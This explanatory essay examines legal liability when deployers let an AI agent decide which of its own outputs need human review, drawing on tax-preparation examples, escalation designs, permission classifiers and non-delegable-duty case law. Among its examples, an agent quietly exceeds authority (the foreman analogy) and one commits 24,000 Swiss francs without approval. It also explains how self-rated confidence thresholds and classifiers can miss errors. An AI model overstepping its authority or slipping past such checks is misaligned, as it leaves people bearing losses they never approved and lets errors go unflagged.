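# When deployers let an AI system decide whether its own work needs checking

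## What it means to let an AI agent decide when it needs checking

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools, for example by opening files, filling in forms, running programs and sending messages. Organisations use AI agents to write software, answer customers, draft reports and prepare accounts. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the agent in its own work, and the provider is the company that develops the agent or puts it on the market. Every deployer has to decide how much of the agent's work a human checks before anyone relies on it. Checking all of it is slow, and the alternative is to let the agent pick out the parts a human should check and to use the rest without checking it.

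An AI agent raises a flag when it says that a piece of its work needs human attention and explains why. It escalates when it stops and hands a decision to a human instead of acting on it. Silence is the absence of any flag, warning or objection from an adviser or AI agent that could have given one. The arrangement depends on silence because the deployer treats unflagged work as good enough to use.

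Suppose an accountancy firm has an AI agent prepare 1,000 client tax returns. The agent flags some, an accountant reads those, and the firm files the rest unread. Later the tax authority finds a mistake in one of the unread returns. Does the law excuse the firm because the agent didn't flag that return? And how strong was the missing flag as evidence that the return was correct?

A firm's legal responsibility for an error doesn't always depend on how reliably its AI agent flags errors. A court may hold the firm responsible even if the agent hardly ever misses one, because some duties require a result, however carefully the firm chose its help. A court may also forgive reliance on a poor warning system if the firm had no reason to suspect that it was poor. But a firm that wants to argue that it acted reasonably will have to explain why it trusted the agent's work when the agent raised no warning,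 and the court will then have to consider how reliably the agent flags errors.

Products already on sale come close to this example. Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return* describes an AI agent that opens the firm's tax software in a browser, enters data from the client's documents, runs the software's diagnostics and flags anything that needs human judgement. A second AI agent then compares the return with the documents and picks out items likely to matter in an audit. A certified public accountant must deal with those items and submit the return personally. The firm decides whether the accountant also reads everything else.

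### Acting is also deciding not to ask

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models an AI agent that makes a prediction and then either implements it or escalates, with no third option. The agent therefore faces this choice throughout its work, not only when it gets stuck, and it has chosen to implement each time it calls a tool, sends a response or saves a change.

Suppose the tax AI agent comes across a payment to a client from the client's brother, who also owns the business where the client works. The payment could be a gift or wages. The agent treats it as a gift and moves on. It has decided both how to treat the payment for tax and that no accountant needs to check that treatment, but only the first decision appears on the return.

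The same problem can arise even when the instructions are sound. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal-software company Filevine, uses the analogy of a building foreman who is told to pour a foundation by Friday. The concrete truck cannot come until Monday, so the foreman hires another crew at a fifty per cent premium and tells nobody. The foreman meets the deadline, but the client would probably have wanted to be consulted first.

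Some designs make the choice explicit. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from AI agents to people, has the agent choose at each step between continuing, halting and requesting a human. The agent makes a request if its confidence in its next action falls below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if it is stuck in a loop or has used up its allotted steps. The request must state the reason, the context and the input needed from the human. If none of these conditions holds, the agent carries on by default, without having to establish that its work is right. A deployer who sees only the finished tax return therefore cannot tell whether the agent considered the brother's payment and decided it was a gift, or never identified it as doubtful.

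An AI agent may also stay silent because other questions are already waiting for the human. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one human with limited time. An AI agent that lacks a fact can ask for it, search old records for it, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. The paper proves that the best choice depends not only on the AI agent's own uncertainty but also on how much other work it has and which other questions are waiting. This is a sensible way to use a person's attention, but it makes silence harder to interpret, since the AI agent may search instead of asking partly because the human is busy. The model also assumes that a successful search always finds the correct answer, whereas a tax AI agent that finds last year's figure in the client's file can't be sure it is correct.

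### Where the decision can sit

A deployer can set a rule in advance for when an AI agent's work needs checking. The *National Law Review* article would bar any AI agent from emailing a client, an opponent or a court until a human clicks to release the message. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, for instance when an agent is about to make a payment, permanently delete data or act in an unusual way. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) puts the checkpoints in the application's specification, so they bind without relying on "any individual agent's self-restraint".

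The tax firm could require a partner to read every return with foreign income. That rule would apply however confident the AI agent was, but it would miss wrong returns in categories nobody had thought of and send many correct ones to the partner. Coding products have a similar problem. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) notes that they usually set their interruptions by category of tool, which is a coarse way to separate harmless commands from dangerous ones.

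A separate checker, either a colleague or more software, can make the decision instead. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before each file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August, on most subscription plans, the default would be for a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, to examine each action before it runs. If the classifier blocks an action, the AI agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking for manual approval. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, runs a similar classifier and reports that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in that mode.

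In Claude Code's auto mode, a second system, a classifier, checks the AI agent's actions. The statement in Anthropic's earlier launch notice, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf" sounds as though the agent judges itself. A second system may catch what the agent missed, but this one checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A wrongly claimed tax deduction is none of these, so the classifier could work exactly as designed and still approve every step of preparing an incorrect tax return.

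Finally, the AI agent that does the work can decide whether that work needs checking. The tax firm has chosen this arrangement. Nobody tells the agent which returns to flag, and nothing else inspects the ones it doesn't flag.

In practice the arrangements mix, and it is easy to mistake one for another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives a single escalation rule:

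escalate if *p* < τ, or if the action is irreversible, or if its cost exceeds *B*.

Here *p* is the probability that the action will succeed, τ is the escalation threshold and *B* is the most that the AI agent may spend without approval. The deployer fixes the tests for cost and irreversibility in advance by setting *B* and listing the irreversible actions. The deployer also sets τ, but when *p* is the AI agent's own estimate, an agent that overrates itself will pass the confidence test whatever the value of τ, unless τ is so high that every action goes to a human.

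Deployers can also change the threshold for escalation. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, which can adjust its customer-service AI agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short. If a tax firm did the same in the last week of the filing season, it would get fewer flags even though the returns were no better than the week before.

### Checked for what?

"Checking" covers several jobs, and an organisation can do one of them while believing it has done another.

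Verification means checking that the output is right, for example that the income on a tax return matches the client's documents and the sums add up. Validation means checking that the output is fit for its purpose. An accurate return can still fail the client, say because it spreads a loss over later years when the client needed the refund now. Approval means that someone with the authority to do so lets the return go out in the firm's name. Escalation concerns who decides, and that may be a human even when the AI agent would have answered correctly.

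In a case study in the IMDA framework from PwC Singapore, a professional-services firm, different people do some of these jobs. PwC has AI agents that draft sections of internal reports. Before the agents draft anything, a "use case owner" confirms that the application suits its purpose. The staff who use a draft check its accuracy and completeness and then approve it. Under PwC's guidance, everything the agents write is a first draft, so people review it even if the agent raised no flag.

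People often approve an AI agent's requests without checking them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, and concluded that many were approving by reflex. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, but the gap suggests that people do examine proposals that are worth reading and don't come too often.

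When the AI agent doesn't flag a return, it has decided only that the return doesn't need escalating. The tax firm then files the return as though it had also been verified, judged suitable for the client and approved, but nobody at the firm has done any of these things for that return. At most, a partner approved the whole procedure at the start of the season.

### What deployers do now

AI agents in use already make this choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex work, it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic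 concedes that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Counting stops cannot settle whether it is, because the count leaves out times when the agent should have stopped and did not.

Deployers want this arrangement because human attention is the main expense. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an AI agent that always escalates never reduces the workload it was meant to take over. In tax preparation, for example, Thomson Reuters' *AI-native tax preparation*, a sales page for a competing product, quotes an early customer who estimates that it saves about an hour on each simple return. If an accountant then spends an hour reading the return, that saving is gone. The company still expects a preparer to review each draft, but promises that managers and partners will no longer have to check routine returns for basic errors.

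The pressure grows with the size and number of the tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and office work, and found that more than 10% of users ran three or more AI agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A person is unlikely to follow three such tasks step by step. The IMDA framework generally favours human control, but it says that continuous oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

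Users also tend to give the tools more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the figure passed 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they were still watching. The tax firm has likewise stopped approving each step, but nobody there watches the unflagged returns, so nobody can interrupt the work on them.

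Most large organisations have not gone as far as the tax firm, at least on paper. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG in early 2026, 63% of organisations said they required a human to validate what their AI agents produced, up from 22% a year before. In KPMG's next quarterly survey, the most common plan for controlling the risk was to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each action. By the third quarter, 62% of organisations were building, testing or deploying AI agents, and 49% had defined high-risk situations in which they prohibited autonomous decisions. These figures come from executives describing their own policies, and "validate" could mean anything from a close reading to the kind of reflexive click that Anthropic counted. Anthropic still recommends that people review an AI agent's actions when the stakes are high, as with changes to live systems.

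### Some legal vocabulary

A duty is something the law requires a person to do, or not to do, for someone else's benefit. The accountancy firm owes its clients reasonable care, and it may owe separate duties to the tax authority. A breach is a failure to meet a duty. A defence is a reason a person escapes liability or a penalty even though the other side has proved its case. For example, a competent adviser may have known all the facts and told the person that the tax return was correct.

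A principal is a person for whom a legal agent acts, and whom the legal agent can bind by acting within the authority given. An independent contractor agrees to deliver a result and keeps control over how to do the work. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence on the job, while someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence.

An AI agent fits none of these roles. Current law does not treat it as a person, so it owes no duties and nobody can sue it. When a return that the agent didn't flag turns out to be wrong, the blame has to fall on the firm, its staff, the client or the provider, or on no one.

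## Duties that stay with a person whoever does the work

The law sometimes imposes a non-delegable duty, which means that if a helper does the work carelessly, the person who handed it over is still responsible, even if they chose a good helper and had no reason to worry. The name is a little misleading, because someone who owes such a duty can usually have another person do the work.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), Lord Sumption explained that an ordinary duty of care requires people to be careful in what they do themselves, while a non-delegable duty also requires them to ensure that anyone who does the work for them does it carefully. If the helper is careless, the person who owes the duty has broken it, even if it was sensible to trust the helper.

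### A driver whose brakes gave no warning

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a Supreme Court of California case, Ramona Rath hit Kathleen Maloney's stopped car because a hydraulic hose had burst and her brakes failed. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes about three months earlier and fitted the hose so badly that it rubbed against a wheel. He had the car in again two weeks before the accident, after another collision, but did nothing to the brakes. A qualified person who inspected them would have spotted the fault, but Rath could not have, and she had no warning before the hose burst.

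California's Vehicle Code required cars to have working brakes. Because Rath's didn't work, the law presumed she had been negligent unless she could show she had done what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would do. The court agreed that she had, but held her liable anyway because her duty to take reasonable care of her brakes was non-delegable and the mechanic had been careless. It sent the case back only to settle the damages.

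Maloney had also asked for a rule of strict liability, under which drivers would pay for brake failures even if nobody had been careless. Chief Justice Traynor refused, pointing out that the next case might involve failed brakes on one car and a failed stoplight on another, or a pedestrian who trips on bad pavement and makes one driver swerve into another who is speeding. The courts had no rules for deciding who would be strictly liable to whom, and he thought only the legislature could write them.

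A non-delegable duty of care is narrower, because it makes a person liable only if somebody was careless. The Supreme Court of California decided another brake case, *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), on the same day. Dziabas's brake line had burst where someone had soldered it, and nobody knew who had done the soldering or when. The court said that he would escape liability if he could prove that the defect was already there when he bought the car and that no reasonable inspection would have found it afterwards. In that case, neither he nor the businesses that looked after his brakes would have been negligent. The burden of proof was on him, and he had not yet met it.

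An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's negligence without having broken any duty of its own. Under a non-delegable duty, Lady Hale explained in *Woodland*, the defendant has broken its own duty, which was to see that whoever did the work did it without fault. Vicarious liability also doesn't extend to truly independent contractors, such as Rath's mechanic, so whether a duty is non-delegable matters most when such a contractor does the work.

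A duty to supervise a helper, or to choose a competent one, is weaker than any of these, because a person breaks it only by supervising or choosing badly. Rath would have won if that had been her only duty.

Traynor gave reasons for putting the loss on the car's owner. The owner gets most of the benefit from the car, chooses the mechanic, can insist on one with enough money to pay for mistakes, and can demand repayment from the mechanic. The owner can also insure against accidents, and the public has a strong interest in working brakes. Much of this is true of a deployer, who chooses the AI agent, saves money by using it and can buy insurance. Whether the deployer can recover its losses from the provider will depend on the provider's terms.

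### Which duties count

American courts often look to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Traynor cited five of its sections, which prevent people from escaping responsibility by hiring a contractor in these situations:

- The work creates an unreasonable risk of injury unless someone takes special precautions (section 416).
- The person has a duty to keep land or buildings reasonably safe (section 422).
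- The activity threatens death or serious injury unless someone maintains the equipment carefully (section 423).
- A statute or regulation requires safeguards for other people's safety (section 424).
- A public authority has imposed the duty as a condition of granting a franchise (section 428).

Sections 423 and 424 covered Rath's brakes. They would also cover a bus company that let an AI agent decide which buses needed new brakes. An accountancy firm whose AI agent misread a payment probably wouldn't come under any of the five, since they mostly concern physical safety.

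English law has no single theory of when a duty is non-delegable, as Lord Sumption admitted. In *Woodland* he put aside an older group of cases about hazardous work and looked at those in which the defendant had taken someone into its care. The claimant was a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. A contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The lower courts held that the school had done its duty by entrusting the lessons to an apparently competent organisation, as the law firm Mills & Reeve summarises their decisions. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the claim go ahead. Lord Sumption said that such cases have five features:

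1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection, like a child, a patient or a prisoner.
2. The two already had a relationship that put the claimant in the defendant's care and gave the defendant a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant carries out that duty.
4. The defendant has handed over part of the duty to someone else, together with the care or control of the claimant that goes with it.
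5. That other person was negligent in doing the very thing the defendant had handed over, and not in some collateral respect.

The school had control over the child and had passed that control on. It didn't need control over the pool or the swimming teacher.

Lady Hale tested this result with three imaginary pupils, all hurt by careless swimming staff. Amelia's parents pay for her school, so she can sue under the contract. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's school is state-funded and uses a contractor, so without a non-delegable duty she gets nothing from the school. Lady Hale thought an ordinary person would find this hard to understand.

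Most duties are not like this. Lord Sumption warned against widening the exception until it displaced the rule, and he approved earlier decisions that kept it narrow. A local authority that hired a taxi firm to drive children to school was not liable for the firm's negligence, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for negligence at a hospital that treated soldiers' families, because it had arranged the treatment without undertaking to provide it. In cases like these, the defendant need only take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor.

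The fifth feature also excludes what lawyers call collateral negligence. If the swimming contractor's van had scraped a parked car on the way to the pool, the school would not have had to pay for the damage, because driving there was not part of teaching or supervising the children.

Courts may now be drawing this boundary more widely. In *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), a man said that a priest had abused him when he was 13. Clyde & Co's *A New Frontier for Institutional Liability* (2026) reports that the High Court of Australia overturned a contrary precedent and held that a helper's intentional crime can breach a non-delegable duty. So in Australia, at least, an institution can't escape liability just because its helper did something quite opposed to the task.

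### Deadlines and signatures

Statutes and court rules also create non-delegable duties, and these need not involve danger or dependence. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Boyle* (1985), Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's will, had filed the estate's tax return three months late. He had hired an experienced lawyer and given him all the records. He and his wife asked the lawyer about progress several times, and each time the lawyer said he would tell them when the return was due and file it in plenty of time. But the lawyer's office had left the date off its calendar. Boyle had good reason to take the lawyer's silence to mean that nothing was due yet, and he learned of the deadline only after it had passed.

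The tax authority charged the estate a penalty of $17,124. The statute allowed an excuse for "reasonable cause", and the court accepted that hiring a lawyer was prudent. But it said that Boyle's reliance on the lawyer, though it might resolve the matter between the two of them, did not affect his duty under the statute. The court reasoned that anyone can find out a deadline and make sure the return goes in on time, and that a government with millions of taxpayers needs a clear rule. It left open the case of a taxpayer who was incapable of meeting the deadline, and four justices wrote separately to stress that point. The court also treated mistaken advice on tax law differently, because most taxpayers cannot check it.

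This duty is harsher than Rath's. The government had to prove only that the return was late, not that the lawyer had been careless, and Boyle then needed an excuse that the law accepted. The spread of electronic filing has not softened the rule. According to The Tax Adviser, a later court kept it partly because taxpayers can still mail a paper return, as they could in 1985.

A duty can also be personal in a stronger sense, where nobody else may do the work. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign papers filed in court. Under the version the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the signature certified that the lawyer had read the paper and, after reasonable inquiry, believed it had a proper basis in fact and law. Ray LeFlore had signed papers alleging that the other side had forged his client's signature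 on some film contracts. The trial judge found that the allegation had no factual basis and that LeFlore had not investigated it enough. The judge imposed a $100,000 sanction on LeFlore's firm and later shifted half of it to LeFlore himself.

The Supreme Court held that only LeFlore could be punished. Justice Scalia wrote that a lawyer who signs a court paper represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment", and cannot leave that judgment to a partner or a trusted subordinate. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that sanctions on firms would encourage them to monitor their lawyers. The rule has since changed in the direction Marshall favored, and its current text, which EDRM reproduces, normally makes the firm jointly responsible. The Court has also held that clients who sign court papers take on a personal, non-delegable responsibility.

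Rath would have met her duty if the mechanic she left her brakes to had done the job well, but LeFlore could not have met his by having an excellent colleague check the papers. If a lawyer bound by that version of the rule had signed a document without reading it because an AI agent raised no flag, the certificate would have been false even if the document was entirely correct.

### Why a missing flag may be no defence

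Put together, these cases suggest an argument against a deployer that relied on an AI agent's silence:

1. The deployer owed a duty that someone take reasonable care over certain work, whoever did it.
2. The deployer gave that work to an AI agent.
3. The work did not get reasonable care.
4. The AI agent's silence shows, at most, that it was reasonable for the deployer to rely on it.

If all four are true, the deployer has broken its duty, and the missing flag is no defence.

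The fourth premise has the best support. *Maloney* accepted that the brakes gave no warning, but used this only to decide whether Rath herself had been negligent. *Boyle* accepted that hiring a lawyer was prudent, but held that relying on him to meet the deadline did not excuse the late return. In *Woodland*, Lady Hale quoted an earlier case in which an employer could not defend itself by showing that it had given a safety duty to someone it reasonably believed was competent. A reasonable belief that the helper would have spoken up can hardly be a better defence than a reasonable belief that the helper was competent.

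The first premise is often false. For example, the accountancy firm that files its unflagged tax returns unread mostly serves adults who run their own affairs. They are not in its custody and would not satisfy Lord Sumption's five features. They may have a better claim in contract. Lord Sumption noted that people who contract to do work normally promise that whoever they get to do it will do it carefully. So unless the firm's terms say otherwise, a client may be able to argue that the firm promised a carefully prepared return, and that the AI agent's apparent reliability makes no difference.

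If the firm had only promised to arrange for someone else to prepare the returns, its duty would be much narrower. It would have to take reasonable care to choose competent help, and the AI agent's record of flagging errors would then matter a good deal. The wording of the engagement letter could therefore decide whether it matters that the agent flagged no errors.

### Is the AI agent the hose or the mechanic?

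The second premise assumes that giving work to an AI agent is like giving it to a person. In *Maloney*, Rath relied on a hose and a mechanic. Both failed without warning, but the law treated them differently. An owner is liable for a burst hose only if someone was careless about it, while a mechanic's carelessness is enough by itself to make the owner liable. So it matters whether an AI agent is more like the hose or the mechanic.

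In Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (2026), tax lawyer Pramod Kumar Siva argues that AI is a tool, like a calculator, and not a junior colleague. He says that users prompt it rather than supervise it, and that it has no duty of loyalty, so a lawyer who relies on it without checking has failed in personal competence rather than in supervision. Drawing on *Boyle*, he also argues that lawyers can't delegate confirming that a cited case exists, because this takes no legal judgement and so is more like meeting a deadline than taking advice on tax law.

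The conclusion about citations seems right, but calling AI a tool doesn't do much to support it. If an AI agent is only a tool, then the deployer has not delegated the work to anyone, and a person who uses a good tool carefully may not be at fault when it fails because of a hidden defect. The court left that defence open to the car owner in *Clark*. Siva avoids this result only because he adds a separate duty to verify the output. The calculator comparison also fits an AI agent less well than it fits a chatbot. People give AI agents goals, watch them and interrupt them, and an agent may choose dozens of steps that nobody specified.

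Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would decide case by case, and separately for each stage of a task if necessary. When a person controls every step, the AI is a tool and the ordinary rules on defective products apply. When a person sets a goal and the AI agent works out how to reach it, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor and asks who controlled the means. When the agent takes a course that nobody approved, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic and detour", the traditional term for leaving the job to run a personal errand.

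In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao asks whether a large payment was ever part of their shared plan, or whether the agent chose that route without asking him.

This is a useful way to divide the cases, but it helps less with non-delegable duties than with other kinds of liability. Courts usually ask whether someone is an independent contractor because the answer may free the person who hired them, but a non-delegable duty stays with that person either way. An AI agent's detours might still count as collateral, like the contractor's van, although after *AA* an Australian court would probably examine that argument closely. California has ruled out one version of it. AB 316, as Yao describes it, stops a defendant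 that built, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. The law doesn't decide whether the defendant owed a duty.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the statement's reasoning. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires another person who is liable and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer could still be vicariously liable for an employee who misused an AI system. But someone who owes a non-delegable duty, such as a hospital or an employer, is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm that the duty was meant to prevent, even if using AI was not negligent.

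On this view, a court can hold the deployer liable without deciding whether the AI agent is a contractor. That fits Lady Hale's explanation, in which the defendant breaks its own duty. But the statement does not bind the courts, and Mishcon de Reya notes that English judges have yet to show how they will deal with such claims.

### Can there be a breach if software can't be negligent?

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose the payment from the client's brother, which the tax firm's AI agent treated as a gift, was really wages from the brother's business. Suppose also that the provider tested the agent properly and the firm chose it with care. The return is wrong, but it isn't clear that anyone was careless. Traynor wrote that a non-delegable duty applies when someone has caused harm negligently, and Lord Sumption's fifth feature requires negligence by a third party. If software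 can't be negligent, and no human was, nobody seems to have broken the duty.

A client could reply that the court should judge the work rather than the worker. On that view, if an accountant preparing this return with reasonable care would have noticed who owned the business, the return did not get reasonable care, even though the software that prepared it has no legal duties. *Woodland* gives this argument some support, quoting Lord Browne-Wilkinson's view that a hospital can be liable for a staff member's negligent act even if the staff member personally owed the patient no duty. But that staff member was a person who could have been more careful, so a court would still have to extend the reasoning to cover software.

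That step looks easier in England than in California. English judges describe the duty as the defendant's own, so they can ask directly whether the defendant made sure the work was done with proper care. Traynor described the owner as liable for someone else's negligence, so a California court that followed his wording would have to identify someone else who was negligent.

The client might find a careless person among those who built or set up the AI agent, such as an engineer at the provider who ignored bad test results or a consultant who connected the agent to the wrong client files. In *Clark*, the car owner had broken a safety statute, so he had to prove that none of the people he had engaged was careless. A deployer in that position could find it very hard to prove the same about an AI agent whose workings it can't inspect. Without such a statute, the client would usually have to find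 the careless person, and would face the same difficulty.

A court that judges only the work risks treating every wrong return as proof of a lack of care. That would make the firm guarantee the result and introduce the strict liability that Traynor refused to adopt. The court can avoid this by still comparing the work with what a careful human would have done. If the client had hidden the brother's ownership of the business, a good accountant could have made the same mistake, and the firm would not be in breach.

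An AI agent might make fewer mistakes overall than accountants do but still make some that no careful accountant would. Under this comparison, the firm that deployed it would be liable for those mistakes, because its duty is to take care with each client's return, not to do well on average.

Some scholars would change the law instead, and Herbosch (2025) lists several of their proposals in *Liability for AI Agents*. Alicia Lai would make AI systems legal persons, adding another party that could be held responsible. Mihailis Diamantis has a "labor model" of corporate liability for algorithms that starts from the employment relationship. Renee Henson would extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI, which would allow liability without proof of carelessness.

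Herbosch thinks such large changes are unnecessary. He thinks AI agents are mostly like traditional products and that courts have dealt with similar problems before. In medical negligence cases, for instance, it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient. He would make smaller adjustments, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That could help an injured person sue the provider. It would not settle whether the tax firm broke a promise to its client that the return would get reasonable care, which depends on what the firm undertook, not on whether the AI agent was defective.

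Whether software can be negligent doesn't matter for duties like Boyle's. If an AI agent was supposed to remind an executor about a filing date and didn't, the return is still late, and the penalty applies unless the executor has an excuse.

### Should the deployer be the one to pay?

The legal scholar Glanville Williams attacked non-delegable duties in 1956. He thought that only the person at fault should be liable, and doubted that the usual practical argument, that the contractor might be unable to pay, justified such complicated rules. He said contractors were often much richer than the people who hired them. In *Woodland*, Lady Hale replied that large organisations now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors who may have little insurance.

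With AI agents, Williams's point regains some of its force. A small accountancy firm may be using a product from one of the richest companies in the world, and making the firm pay first seems odd if that company was at fault. But the AI agent has no money, and an injured client may not be able to prove that the provider did anything wrong. If the firm doesn't pay, the client may bear the loss despite having no say in whether the firm used an AI agent or read its work.

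The firm can then try to recover the money from the provider, and the missing flag could matter after all in that dispute. The court said of Boyle and his lawyer that reasonable reliance may resolve the matter between the two of them. Similarly, if the provider promised that its AI agent would flag doubtful payments, the firm can complain that it didn't.

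## When an adviser's silence counts as advice

Many duties are less strict than the one Robert Boyle failed to meet, and require only that a person act honestly or take reasonable care. Someone who followed an expert's advice can often show both. In the expert-advice defence, a person argues that they acted in good faith because a competent adviser who knew all the facts told them their conduct was lawful or correct.

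An AI agent that raises no flag hasn't told the deployer anything, so a deployer who wants to use this defence has to argue that an adviser can give advice by staying silent. People have made that argument about lawyers and accountants in American courts and have mostly lost. They lost for different reasons, some of which fit an AI agent better than others.

### What the defence requires

Michael Markowski was the chairman of a brokerage firm that had closed because it was short of capital. In March 1991, examiners from the industry's self-regulating body came to inspect the firm's records. His lawyer told them to put the records down and leave, and one of the lawyer's partners called the police, who removed the examiners. The firm handed over nothing until May. The regulator fined Markowski $50,000 and suspended him for two years. He appealed, arguing in part that he had relied on his lawyer.

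He lost. The Second Circuit's *Markowski v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1994), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York, lists what a person must show to use the defence:

1. They told the lawyer everything relevant.
2. They asked whether their conduct was legal.
3. The lawyer advised them that it was.
4. They relied on that advice in good faith.

Even someone who shows all four, the court added, has "only one factor for consideration" and not a complete defence.

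The court also said that any assurance the lawyer might have given Markowski that the firm was producing the documents was a report from someone given a job, not legal advice. A senior officer may rely on such a report only until he knows, or has reason to know, that the job isn't getting done. Markowski knew by the first afternoon, because an official had telephoned him to complain. An AI agent's message that it has finished a tax return is more like such a report than like advice.

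American tax law has its own version of the defence. A taxpayer who substantially understates the tax due owes a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, unless they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. In *Stephen G. Woodsum and Anne R. Lovett v. Commissioner* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court applied a three-part test from *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000). The adviser must be a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance. The taxpayer must give the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and must actually rely in good faith on the adviser's judgement. Tax regulations define advice as a communication setting out "the analysis or conclusion of a person, other than the taxpayer". They add that it need not take any particular form, and taxpayers have used this to argue that an adviser's silence can count as advice.

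In a criminal fraud case, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant meant to defraud someone. A lawyer's advice is evidence that the defendant lacked that intent, not a separate defence. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Scully* (2017) concerned William Scully, whose company imported foreign versions of prescription drugs and sold them to American doctors. When one doctor wanted reassurance, Scully's lawyer wrote a letter stating that the company had received no notice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, that it was breaking the law. The lawyer's advice therefore relied on the FDA's silence. Scully later asked the FDA about another product, and it replied that it considered foreign-made versions of approved drugs to be unapproved new drugs.

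At his trial, Scully wanted to testify that a second lawyer, a former federal prosecutor, had told him the business was completely legal. The judge refused to allow this unless the lawyer also came to court. The Second Circuit ordered a new trial because the jurors should have decided whether to believe Scully. It also disapproved of asking them whether he had "established" the defence, since he did not have the burden of proof. But a defendant is entitled to a jury instruction about legal advice only if there is some evidence that he honestly sought the advice, gave the lawyer all the facts and honestly followed what the lawyer said.

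Defence lawyers want courts to go further in this direction. The law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2018) calls "advice of counsel defense" something of a misnomer, because relying on a lawyer is just one kind of evidence of good faith. The D.C. Circuit (2004), another federal appeals court, said much the same in *Howard v. SEC*. Some judges disagree and exclude most evidence about lawyers unless the defendant satisfies the whole list.

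Weak evidence of advice might be enough to leave a juror in doubt about Scully's intentions. In a tax penalty case, though, the taxpayer bears the burden of proving reasonable cause, so any gap in the evidence counts against them. A deployer accused of carelessness rather than fraud also has to show more than good intentions.

### Two tax returns with income missing

Stephen Woodsum, the founder of a private equity firm, and his wife, Anne Lovett, had an income of almost $33 million in 2006. About a tenth of it, $3.4 million, came from a financial contract with Deutsche Bank that Woodsum chose to end early. The couple gave their tax preparers more than 160 forms reporting payments from banks and funds, including Deutsche Bank's. The preparers scanned that form into their records but left the $3.4 million out of the 115-page return, for reasons the court never learned.

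On the day the return was due, a tax lawyer from the preparers' firm paged through it with Woodsum and discussed various items. The couple signed it that day. The tax authority had its own copy of the bank's form, noticed the discrepancy and charged them a penalty of $104,295 on top of the tax.

The couple argued that they had hired competent professionals, given them everything they needed and relied on them to include the payment. The government accepted all of this, but the U.S. Tax Court held that it did not address the issue. Nothing showed that the preparers had left the payment out because they had concluded that it wasn't taxable. They had failed to carry out an instruction, and the couple had signed the return without noticing. The court compared the case to *Boyle* because Woodsum needed no special training to know that the payment belonged on his return.

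The couple had another possible excuse, because the regulations are lenient about an isolated slip in arithmetic or copying. But they had not called the preparer as a witness, so they had no evidence that this was a slip. Even if it was, the court said, they still had a duty to read the return and make sure it included all their income.

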